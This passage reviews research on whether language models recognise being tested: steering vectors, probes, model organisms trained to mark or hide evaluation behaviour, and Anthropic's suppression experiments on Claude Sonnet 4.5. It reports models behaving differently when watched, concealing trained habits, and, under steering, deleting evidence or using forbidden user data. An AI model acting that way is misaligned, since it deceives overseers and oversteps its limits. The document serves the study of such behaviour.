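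A self-report test needs steering in the other direction, and this experiment gives very little evidence about whether that works. Before any steering, the four models' average ratings were between 0.03 and 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 3, so suppression could not lower them by more than that. Steering away from the test-like side did not reliably lower them, but the ratings would have looked almost the same if suppression had worked.

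Singh and Chaudhary tested suppression on 200 prompts that their models had confidently classified as evaluations, which left room for the classifications to change. They steered six models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, away from the test-like side at four layers and asked for the classification again. On average, 27% of the classifications changed to deployment. The rate was between 15.5% and 23.5% in the three smallest models and about 40% in the two largest.

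This is better evidence that suppression can have an effect, but the effect may be narrow. The direction came from activations recorded just after an answer to a question about being tested. Subtracting it could change the answer to a similar question without affecting how the model responds to tests in general. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like wording worked better, changing 48% of the classifications, and the two methods together changed 71%. A self-report test can't rely on rewriting because its questions have to stay the same.

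Heidari and colleagues also followed the direction through Olmo's training. In both sizes of Olmo, the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent, and the separation improved after the developers fine-tuned the model on example responses. The researchers compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions from the fine-tuned model and the two later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. Assistant training seems to have sharpened a distinction the model had already learned from text. A researcher who compares base and assistant models should therefore extract a direction from each.

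### Format and context

A direction for being tested is meant to track whether a prompt tests a capability or asks for help, but it could instead track the format of test prompts, such as lettered options or a fixed layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by combining each kind of context with each kind of format. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the probe was a linear classifier. In the standard set-up, Devbunova trained it to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests, then tried it on requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. A second probe learned from all four combinations, so format no longer gave away the answer. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations:

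| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational evaluation prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise format. It responded to a prompt's layout rather than its tone, since rewriting requests in a formal academic tone made almost no difference. The second probe did far better, but it may have used another shortcut, recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Its conversational evaluation prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, while all its deployment prompts came from one collection of user requests.

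Format may matter less in larger models. When Singh and Chaudhary asked models to explain their classifications, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters. The share fell to about 60% in models nearer 12 billion, where reasoning about a prompt's purpose or recognising a known benchmark made up about 35%. The reasons the models gave may not be the real ones.

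Personality questionnaires have the same features that confounded Devbunova's first probe, such as short statements, rating scales and fixed options. If a direction mostly represents that format, suppressing it could move a model's ratings toward the middle of the scale, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a more modest self-description. Contrastive pairs that keep the format identical avoid the most obvious version of this problem, but the researcher still has to choose the wording.

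### The wording of the pairs

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how much that choice matters. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Combining them gave 36 framings, all with the same task text. One evaluation framing describes a trial in which human supervisors watch how the model behaves. The ordinary-use framings include a private chat, a live application that sends requests to the model, and a longer job the model is halfway through.

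The 36 directions depended much more on the wording of the framing than on the tasks. In ten small models, two directions built from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using the last token instead of an average over tokens gave similar results. Of the variation in the directions, 27% was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation wording, and 32% was specific to the ordinary-use wording.

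More tasks would therefore make a direction more precise but not more general. A researcher with 500 pairs that all contrast "AI evaluator" with "real user" could estimate the direction for that contrast very accurately and might still miss much of what other descriptions of a test have in common.

Some of the disagreement between framings is reasonable. "Supervisors are watching this session" and "this question is part of a benchmark" describe different situations, so a model that understood both correctly might represent them differently. The difference matters a lot for self-reports, because the first describes an audience judging the model's conduct, while the second may only suggest that there is a correct answer.

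### Scores that depend on the framing

Researchers have also used these directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, scored 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They measured awareness as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, and found that it rose with model size. They left the Qwen models out of this analysis because those models did not fit the pattern, and suspected that the models had seen benchmark questions in training.

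In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, including Qwen models, and found a different pattern. As model size increased, the AUROC fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion in Gemma 2, while in Qwen 2.5 it rose, fell and partly recovered. The best layer was late in most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models and earlier in the largest ones.

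Noël produced both kinds of trend with a single set of models. The table gives the distance from 0.5 for four sizes of Qwen 2.5, with the supervised trial as the evaluation framing each time:

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| Live application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
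| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Correlations from four models are normally very unreliable. But when Noël split the scoring prompts into halves and calculated the trends separately, most framings showed the same trend in both halves. Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

Noël then divided the variation in the scores among its possible sources. The model itself accounted for 0.8%. Most of the rest came from how particular models responded to particular framings, so a different framing could put the models in a different order. Adding framings would help, but adding scoring prompts would make little difference. In a separate analysis that included unstated details of the procedure, such as which tokens to average, those details were the largest source of variation, at 27.5%.

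Noël attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to wording. The experiment shows that wording could cause such a disagreement, but not that it did in this case. Both studies seem to have used the same 203 pairs from Nguyen and colleagues, and they mostly tested different models. Differences between the models or in unstated details of the procedure seem at least as likely to explain the disagreement.

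### How well a meaningless direction scores

All these studies except Heidari's and Devbunova's used the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. Its test prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions about language models, and its deployment prompts are real requests. Noël found that a simple classifier could separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993 by counting words, without using a model's activations. Words such as "choices" indicated a test prompt, while words such as "write" indicated a deployment prompt.

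With prompts this different, many directions will separate them to some extent. Noël measured this effect by taking Manek's released contrastive pairs and reversing the subtraction for a random selection of them. The resulting direction comes from the same activations but no longer points consistently from deployment toward testing. For four Qwen 2.5 models, these content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. The published score for the 7B model was 0.190, while the content-free average was 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts.

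The scoring partly explains why this seems inconsistent with the random directions in the studies by Nguyen's and Heidari's groups, which had AUROCs of about 0.5. If a random direction has an AUROC of 0.6, the opposite direction has 0.4, and the two average to 0.5. Noël's score counts both as 0.1 away from chance and then takes the best layer, as the two scaling studies did, so a random direction has many layers in which it could score well by luck.

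When Noël corrected Chaudhary and colleagues' earlier scaling result for the advantage of choosing the best layer, the correlation between model size and score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The released files did not allow the stricter comparison with content-free directions. Manek's earlier finding about layers held up less well, because in Noël's reanalysis a different sample of prompts typically moved the best layer by about a quarter of the model's depth, and sometimes by much more.

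Noël's study is a single-author preprint about one method, the average difference between activations. The main calculations use only four models, none larger than 7 billion parameters. Repeating the work on two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, gave the same general pattern but quite different magnitudes. One person chose the 36 framings, and more similar wording would presumably have produced more similar directions. Noël did not steer any models, so the study doesn't show how much the framing changes the effect of suppression.

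Noël also states that the paper is about the estimator, the procedure that produces the direction and its score. It does not address whether models represent being evaluated. They may well do so, even if a direction from a single framing may measure that representation poorly.

### Using several directions

A self-report test should therefore use several directions with independent wording. Suppose a researcher suppresses one direction by five units, as in the two-dimensional example. If a second direction has a cosine of 0.37 with the first, the score along the second falls by only about 1.9 units. Much of what the second direction measures is still present when the model answers the questions. An unchanged self-report could then mean that the researcher suppressed the wrong direction.

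Averaging the directions is one solution. Suppose that each direction combines a shared component with an unrelated part of its own, so that any two of them have the same cosine *c*. The average of *k* directions then has this cosine with the shared component:

√(*c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*))

With *c* at 0.37, a single direction has a cosine of about 0.61 with the shared component, while the average of six directions reaches 0.88 and the average of ten reaches 0.92. Real directions will not fit this model exactly, and the shared component might be something other than being tested, such as formal language about monitoring, so it is worth reporting the result for each direction separately as well. The wording of one pair is an unlikely explanation if agreeableness falls with eight directions out of ten, but it is the first thing to suspect if agreeableness falls with only one.

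Noël estimates that comparing models fairly would take about nine or ten framings, and considerably more under stricter assumptions. Those numbers don't carry over directly to a self-report test, which compares a model with itself, and no number has been established for that purpose. Variety probably matters more than quantity, because ten paraphrases of "you are talking to an AI evaluator" would all repeat the same contrast. A better set would come from different writers, use different formats, and include some framings about people judging the model's character and others about tests of ability. If only the character framings changed the self-reports, that would be more specific evidence of an audience effect than if both kinds did.

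The researcher should also choose the layer, token position and strength before looking at any self-reports. Each choice can change the result, and someone who tried enough combinations would probably find one that made a model sound more modest.

None of this shows that suppressing the directions changes how a model behaves when it recognises a test. Researchers can check this in models trained to respond to tests in a known way, though *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that steering vectors changed such a model's behaviour less than statements in the prompt did.

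## What steering does in models whose response to testing is known

Suppressing an ordinary model's sense of being tested can change its behaviour, but researchers can't tell whether the new behaviour is what the model would have done outside a test. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) illustrates this problem in three open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters: QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

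### Ordinary models have no answer key

The researchers wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair asked for the same thing, but one named a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously fake one. They trained a linear classifier on the models' own written mentions of being tested. They then edited the models' weights instead of their activations, adding or subtracting the classifier's direction in the 800 rows most closely aligned with it.

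The edits had the intended effect on what the models wrote. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, QwQ mentioned being tested in 22.9% of its responses before the edits. This rate fell to zero after suppression and rose to 54.7% after the opposite edit. The other two models' rates also fell to zero after suppression and rose well above their starting levels after the opposite edit.

To measure behaviour, the researchers asked for harmful actions such as forging a transcript, either from a real university or from "Test University". They counted how often each model used the tool that would produce the document:

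| Model | University | Unedited | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Hypothetical | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Hypothetical | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Hypothetical | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Suppression made QwQ and Distill-Qwen somewhat more cautious and Qwen3 much less so. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model that suspects a test may comply to please the examiner or because nothing real is at stake, and that suspicion had made Qwen3 comply less. They could be right, but Qwen3 complied more often after both suppression and strengthening, which also fits a general weakening of its refusals. The researchers allowed suppression edits up to five times as large as the strengthening ones, so suppression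 could have weakened refusals more.

The effects may also depend on the task. When a judge model rated written responses to HarmBench and to the paired requests, the edits did not significantly change how often the models complied. Abdelnabi and Salem think the judge may have missed partial compliance.

Even if the edits removed only the sense of being tested, nobody could check the result for Qwen3, because nobody knows how often it would forge a transcript for a user it believed was real. Self-reports have the same problem. If a model's agreeableness rating falls from 4.7 to 3.9 under suppression, there is no record of the rating it would give when it didn't think it was being tested to compare with the 3.9.

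One solution is to build a "model organism", a model whose response to testing is known, named by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Researchers train it to do one thing when it recognises a test and another when it doesn't, then check whether suppressing its sense of being tested produces the second behaviour during a test.

### A model that writes differently for evaluators

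Hua, Qin and colleagues built a model organism for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026). They trained Llama Nemotron, a reasoning model with 49 billion parameters, to write Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in code that state what kind of data a function expects, so they are harmless and easy to count. The model also learned to use emojis only with real users and to treat every interaction with Wood Labs, a fictional evaluation company, as an evaluation.

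The first of the two training steps was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model learns from invented texts that describe it as having certain habits. The second was further fine-tuning to make the habits more reliable, because after the first step the model often failed to treat a mention of Wood Labs as a sign of evaluation.

Hua and colleagues built their steering vector from contrastive pairs, using the original model before either training step. A vector from the trained model might have encoded the habit of writing type hints, so that subtracting it would be like telling the model to leave them out. The original model had not learned to connect type hints with evaluation, so its vector is much less likely to work that way. Steering toward deployment with this vector reduced the trained model's evaluation behaviour.

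In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua tested the same vector on the model after its first training step. They gave it coding questions with its written reasoning switched on or off, and with prompts that suggested evaluation or deployment to varying degrees. Even without reasoning, the model generally used more type hints when the prompts suggested evaluation. Steering moved type-hint use in the intended direction with and without reasoning. The researchers discarded 17% of the answers in the no-reasoning condition because the model sometimes reasoned when told not to. The result matters for self-reports because many questionnaires allow only a number as an answer, which leaves the model no room to mention a test.

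Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, instead left the reasoning on and resampled parts of it until their detector found no mention of evaluation. Type hints were still more common in evaluation than in deployment, by 7.0 percentage points in a Nemotron model organism and 65.3 points in a smaller one based on Qwen3.5. A researcher therefore can't conclude that suppression has worked just because the model has stopped writing about tests.

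### A model that marks its answers

The model learned the Wood Labs cue in training, but a real model would have to recognise a test from ordinary cues. The organism in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, comes closer to this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning.

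The researchers generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the marker when they believe they are being evaluated. After training on these documents, the model used the marker but also reasoned at length about whether it should. The researchers had another model remove that reasoning, then trained the first model on the edited responses and on pairs contrasting edited and unedited versions. Across 16 sets of prompts, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned a user's intention to evaluate the model fell from 8.8% in the original model to 0.3% in the trained model. The share that described the prompt as a test question fell from 10.1% to 3.4%.

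In the main experiments, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the organism that it was an X100 model. It marked 5.0% of its answers on HarmBench with this prompt, and 94.3% when the researchers added that it was undergoing capability evaluation. When they instead added that it was not being evaluated, the rate was below 1% on every benchmark. Telling it that an enterprise customer was using it had much less effect. The researchers note that this may be because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

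For steering, they compared five directions built from the original model. The most effective one came from the 16 pairs that Hua and colleagues wrote. The researchers added it at six layers, with a length at each layer of 10% or 12% of a typical activation. The table compares it with the statements in the prompt:

| Benchmark | X100 prompt only | Told it is being evaluated | Told it is not | Steered toward evaluation | Steered toward deployment |
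|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |

Disruption alone is unlikely to explain the steering results, because steering in opposite directions moved the marker in opposite directions on HarmBench and WildChat. But all five directions were meant to capture evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show what effect a meaningless direction of the same length would have had.

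### Where suppression is weakest

If the rate under "not being evaluated" is taken as the organism's untested behaviour, the effect of suppression can be expressed as a share of the gap it closes:

share closed = (unsteered − suppressed) ÷ (unsteered − untested)

Steering closed about 95% of the gap on HarmBench and WildChat, 41% on BBH, 21% on TruthfulQA and only 9% on MMLU. It worked best on the datasets that the model organism rarely recognised as tests.

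Part of the reason is that near 100%, a large change in odds appears as a small change in percentage. Steering divided the odds of a marker (marked answers divided by unmarked ones) by about 34 on MMLU, 26 on HarmBench and 19 on WildChat. These figures are rough because some rest on a handful of responses. The effect was also much smaller on BBH and larger on TruthfulQA. Still, the figures suggest that steering had about as strong an effect on MMLU as on HarmBench, where the organism was close to omitting the marker before steering.

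A personality questionnaire looks more like MMLU than a real conversation. A model may recognise it as a test so strongly that the same suppression barely changes its answers, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model's self-description is stable.

Stronger steering can lower the marker rate further, but it can also reduce accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, steering with 12% of a typical activation per layer lowered the marker rate from 98.1% to 46.6% and hardly affected accuracy. At 14%, the marker rate fell to 29.6%, but accuracy also dropped by 7.4 percentage points. Self-report items such as "I make friends easily" have no correct answers, so a researcher using them would have to check for this damage by measuring accuracy on other questions at the same strength.

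These results probably overstate how well the "not being evaluated" statement would work on self-reports. After reading that one sentence, the organism ignored very strong cues on MMLU, which seems to contradict the earlier argument that a model taking a questionnaire is unlikely to believe such a promise. But its training documents had taught it an explicit rule about when to use the marker, and some of its later training examples contained the sentence about capability evaluation. It may have applied the rule to the prompt's wording without changing its assessment of the questions. An ordinary model has no comparable rule to apply when rating its own agreeableness.

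### Exam questions and examiners

The marker also tracks one kind of evaluation awareness much better than another. Donnelly and colleagues compared the organism's markers with what the original model had written about the same prompts. The organism marked 72.4% of its answers when the original model had described the prompt as a test question, and 16.5% otherwise. It marked 10.6% when the original model had inferred that the user wanted to evaluate it, and 23.7% otherwise.

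These inferences about users occurred mostly on safety benchmarks, where the organism rarely used the marker. This probably explains why the second relationship is reversed. Either way, the marker mostly reflects recognition of exam-style questions. Impression management requires an audience, so the organism is a better check on whether steering can suppress "this is a test question" than on whether it can suppress "someone is assessing me".

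### Steering can work where reading fails

Since the marker shows which prompts the organism treated as evaluations, Donnelly and colleagues could also check whether researchers can read this from its activations. They tried three kinds of method, all built on the original model so that none could learn what the marker meant:

- Ten linear probes, some from contrastive prompts and others from written mentions of testing.
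- Twenty-two readouts from the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation makes the model more likely to write later. The researchers looked for words such as "benchmark" and "assessment".
- Activation Oracles, copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment.

They tested how well each method predicted the marker within four sets of prompts, and took the median AUROC. The methods did best just before the organism began to reason, where the best probe reached 0.661, the best lens readout 0.717 and the best oracle 0.632. No method was reliable across all four sets. Twelve neutral directions had a 95th percentile of 0.692 at the same position, so the best probe's score was within the range that a neutral direction could reach by chance.

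The direction from Hua and colleagues' pairs was the best one for steering, but its median AUROC as a probe was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. A direction can steer well even if it classifies prompts badly. Suppose a layer has two activations, the marker appears whenever the first exceeds 4, and the researcher's direction is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (5, 1) gets a marker and scores 3.8, while a prompt with (3, 6) gets no marker but scores 6.6, so the probe ranks them in the wrong order. Subtracting five times the direction still turns (5, 1) into (2, −3), which removes the marker. The second activation distorts the probe's scores because it varies between prompts for unrelated reasons, but it doesn't stop the subtraction from lowering the first.

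The set-up probably contributed too, because each probe read one layer at one position, while the steering acted on six layers. The probes also had to separate prompts from the same collection, and these prompts may differ only slightly in how test-like they are.

Montoya and colleagues' probes did better. Although trained on contrasts unrelated to coding, they remained predictive on coding responses with all detected mentions of evaluation removed, with an AUROC of 0.81 in the Nemotron organism and 0.71 in the Qwen3.5 one. The contexts in that study were designed to look like evaluation or deployment, which may have made the difference easier to detect than it was within a single benchmark. Probes can therefore detect the difference in some settings, but a probe that works in one may fail in another.

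For a self-report test, researchers can't tell from a direction's AUROC, whether good or poor, if steering with it will work. A lower score after steering doesn't confirm that suppression worked either, because subtracting a direction automatically lowers the score along it, whether or not the model still recognises the test. A better check is whether suppression restores a behaviour that the model is known to change when it is tested.

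### Recognising a test and acting on it

Steering could also restore the right behaviour by changing the model's choice of action rather than its recognition of the context. A model organism has to do both, and a vector that contrasts evaluation with deployment might affect either step. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) separates the two steps in a model fine-tuned to behave differently when evaluated, using context probes for the situation and behaviour probes for the choice of action.

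Steering with an implicit context probe made the organism behave more as it does in evaluations, without a proportional increase in written mentions of being tested. This supports the view that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour without the model first writing about it. Further experiments, which combined steering with ablation (removing a component to see what changes), suggested that writing about being tested then reinforces the change in behaviour. The importance of these mentions may vary between models, since Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing them had at most small effects on answers.

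For self-reports, it matters whether a steering direction represents the context or the behaviour. Steering with a direction that represents "answer modestly" would lower a model's rating of its own agreeableness even if the model still detected an evaluator. The result would look the same as an audience effect, but the researcher would have changed the answer directly.

The study also tested nine steering strategies on Kimi-K2.5, the open model that showed the most evaluation awareness in its survey. Four came from Anthropic's published reports on its Claude models. Only one of these, a contrast between fictional and real situations, transferred to Kimi-K2.5, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new strategy could raise or lower written awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. According to the study, this suggests that the direction represents talk of being tested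 rather than harmfulness. If so, suppressing it might stop the model from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognising one. The reduction in harm at every strength also shows that steering can have a side effect that doesn't vary with the concept it is meant to control.

### From type hints to self-descriptions

In the type-hint experiments, steering with a direction taken from an untrained model can reduce a learned response to testing without changing the prompt. A self-report test requires the same kind of intervention, but it is harder because self-descriptions differ from type hints.

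A type hint is a small addition to an answer that the model would give anyway, and the training documents stated the rule for using it. A self-rating is the whole answer, and if ordinary models do flatter themselves for evaluators, they probably learned to do so from many examples of people and assistants describing themselves. There may then be no single link between recognizing a test and responding to it that steering could break. Evaluation directions also come from prompts such as "You're an AI being evaluated by experts", which describe the model as well as its audience. Steering along such a direction could change how the model represents itself, which would matter far more for a personality item than for a coding task.

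Donnelly and colleagues asked their organism, with no system prompt, whether it had been trained to output any special tokens. It reasoned that the matter might be confidential and replied that it didn't add any beyond those needed for ordinary language. In another example, the system prompt identified it as an X100 model, and it explained the marker correctly. The researchers could not tell whether the concealment came from the documents or from the later training against discussing the marker. These are individual examples with different questions, so they don't establish an audience effect. They show that training a model to keep quiet about a habit may also make its self-reports about it false.

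A better check would use a model trained to describe itself differently to evaluators. Researchers could start from one original model and train three versions, shown here with invented agreeableness ratings:

| Version | Rating for evaluators | Rating for users | Expected effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters evaluators | 4.6 | 3.6 | Falls toward 3.6 |
| Flatters everyone | 4.6 | 4.6 | Stays at 4.6 |
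| Modest with evaluators | 3.6 | 4.6 | Rises toward 4.6 |

Testing the version that flatters everyone would show whether the method raises false alarms. Testing the version that is modest with evaluators would show whether the direction simply makes models sound humbler, because suppression should raise that version's rating. If suppression lowered the rating of the version that flatters evaluators from 4.6 to 3.9, it would close 70% of the gap.

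Researchers should take the steering direction from the original model, as Hua and colleagues did, and use cues that the original model already associates with being judged, instead of a code word such as Wood Labs. The questionnaire items would have to be identical in both settings, with only the surrounding conversation changed, because otherwise the items would reveal the setting. Researchers could also train some versions only on examples of self-descriptions, without documents that state the rule, since this is probably closer to how an ordinary model would acquire the habit. If suppression worked on a model that had learned the rule from documents but failed on one that had learned from examples, its success with type hints would be a poor guide to how well it works on self-reports.

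## What developers found when they suppressed evaluation awareness

Researchers who build a model organism know which behaviour depends on recognising a test because they trained it in. A developer about to release a commercial model doesn't know whether the model's good behaviour in safety tests would continue outside them. Anthropic has tried to find out by suppressing evaluation awareness in several of its Claude models and repeating the tests. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

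Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the most detailed of these experiments. The model behaved better in safety tests than earlier Claude models, but it often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

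### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training

Anthropic first compared the finished model with an early snapshot saved partway through training. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the middle layer to find the features whose activity had increased most on each of several sets of prompts.

In one set, the synthetic honeypots, the model receives instructions and company emails that give it an opportunity to do something unethical in its own interest, such as deleting evidence. The feature that increased most on these prompts was labeled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers measured the features before the model had written a response, so its own remarks about testing can't explain the increase.

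A feature for AI self-reflection decreased more than any other on questions about the model's opinions of itself, humans and society. Anthropic suggests that training may have made the model less inclined to answer questions about itself reflectively. If so, the change would probably affect its answers to every audience, so suppressing evaluation awareness would not reveal it.

The researchers also looked for awareness that Sonnet 4.5 did not put into words. Before a model chooses each token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. They combined the logits of Sonnet 4.5 with those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4:

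amplified = new + *α* × (new − old)

Setting *α* to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, −1 gives Sonnet 4, and 1 doubles the difference between them. The amplified model mentioned testing more often, and earlier in its responses. In one scenario it wrote that the situation seemed designed to put it under pressure, while Sonnet 4.5 had treated the same prompt as real. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 can recognise a test without mentioning it. This is weak evidence, because exaggerating the difference between two models could also produce suspicion that neither had.

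### Fourteen directions and a hundred temptations

To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features. Four of these had become more active during training, and the researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model wrote about being tested. The features' labels include "fictional / hypothetical" and "living in a simulation or dream".

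The other four directions came from contrastive pairs:

- a fictional scenario and a real one
- a hypothetical situation and the current one
- an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and an assistant having a conversation with a user
- a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing and no statement at all

Only the last two pairs describe someone testing the model. Most of the other directions seem to represent something closer to "this isn't real". Being tested and being in an unreal scenario are nearly the same idea when the scenario is a staged crime, since a model that doubts the crime is real has good reason to suspect a test. A personality questionnaire is different, because the questions are real whether or not anyone judges the answers. Suppressing the model's sense that something is fictional might not change its sense that it has an audience.

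The researchers steered at every token. They tuned the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without making the output incoherent, and excluded responses that a classifier marked as garbled.

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in more than 80% of the 100 honeypots and never took a misaligned action, such as deleting the evidence. Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these mentions. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most directions, the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

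As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features. This reduced the mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions. If they tested each random feature on all 100 prompts, that makes about 1,000 responses, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 8%. The lower rates are less convincing because a model with a true misalignment rate of 3% would still produce no misaligned actions in 100 responses about one time in twenty, so chance could explain a difference of two or three responses. The random features had the same length as the chosen SAE features but not the contrastive vectors, which varied in length and may have disturbed the model more.

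The effect depended heavily on the scenario:

| Scenarios | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sabotage test had only 50 prompts, so a few percent is only one response or a handful. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in over 40% of these scenarios. Anthropic considers the results a sign that Sonnet 4.5 is fairly well aligned and that its good behaviour doesn't depend only on recognising tests.

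Suppressing almost any of the directions reduced the early snapshot's mentions of testing to zero. Its misaligned actions also increased by more than the finished model's did, in some cases to a higher rate than Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement over training came from evaluation awareness and some did not. That is plausible, but the finished model recognised tests more readily, so the same steering may have left more of its awareness in place, which could also explain the difference. Similarly, in the marker experiments with Qwen, steering closed much less of the gap on prompts that the organism almost always recognised as tests.

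### Competing explanations

In one honeypot, the model plays an AI assistant that has been sharing a company's private techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to reveal this, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them and said it would be open about the situation. When the researchers suppressed the direction that contrasts testing with conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

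Anthropic sees the change as suggestive evidence that unverbalized awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal, since the unsteered response did not mention a test. But the steered model deleted the files without any written reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual even for models that misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every natural action available without considering the ethics, or may have somewhat damaged its reasoning. In either case, the original refusal may not have depended on the model believing it was being tested.

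The directions might also represent something besides evaluation awareness. Anthropic gives the example of a vector that averages a pure awareness direction with a pure direction for ethical behaviour. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so subtracting five units along it removes about 3.5 units of both. Misaligned actions would then increase even if awareness had no effect on behaviour. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, because the contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features don't seem to represent ethics.

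Even if the directions contain only awareness, it is unclear how awareness improves behaviour. The model may be strategically deceptive, behaving well because someone is watching. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could instead simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the results don't require deception. Similarly, a driver who passes a police car may slow down to avoid a fine, or because the car reminds her of the speed limit. Self-reports would be ambiguous in the same way, since a model that rates its own honesty lower under suppression may have lost a reason to impress someone, or only a reminder of what honesty requires.

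Anthropic also suggests that some directions affect whether the model mentions a test, while others affect whether it recognises one. This would explain why every direction reduced mentions but only some changed the model's actions.

### Longer conversations

Anthropic ran a second experiment using automated audits, in which another AI model sets up a situation, talks to the tested model over several turns and looks for concerning behaviour. The researchers used 50 sets of audit instructions. They lowered the steering strength because the original strength degraded the model's output in long conversations.

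Suppressing several of the directions reduced mentions of testing and increased concerning behaviour. Suppressing either the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the contrast between fiction and reality increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features, but no condition made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did without steering. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

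In one audit, the model had to train a content moderation system and had access to real user data marked "Do Not Use". Without steering, it left the data out. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that this violated the stated policy. In this conversation, the model still described its conduct accurately after suppression changed it, but we can't tell from one transcript how often that happens.

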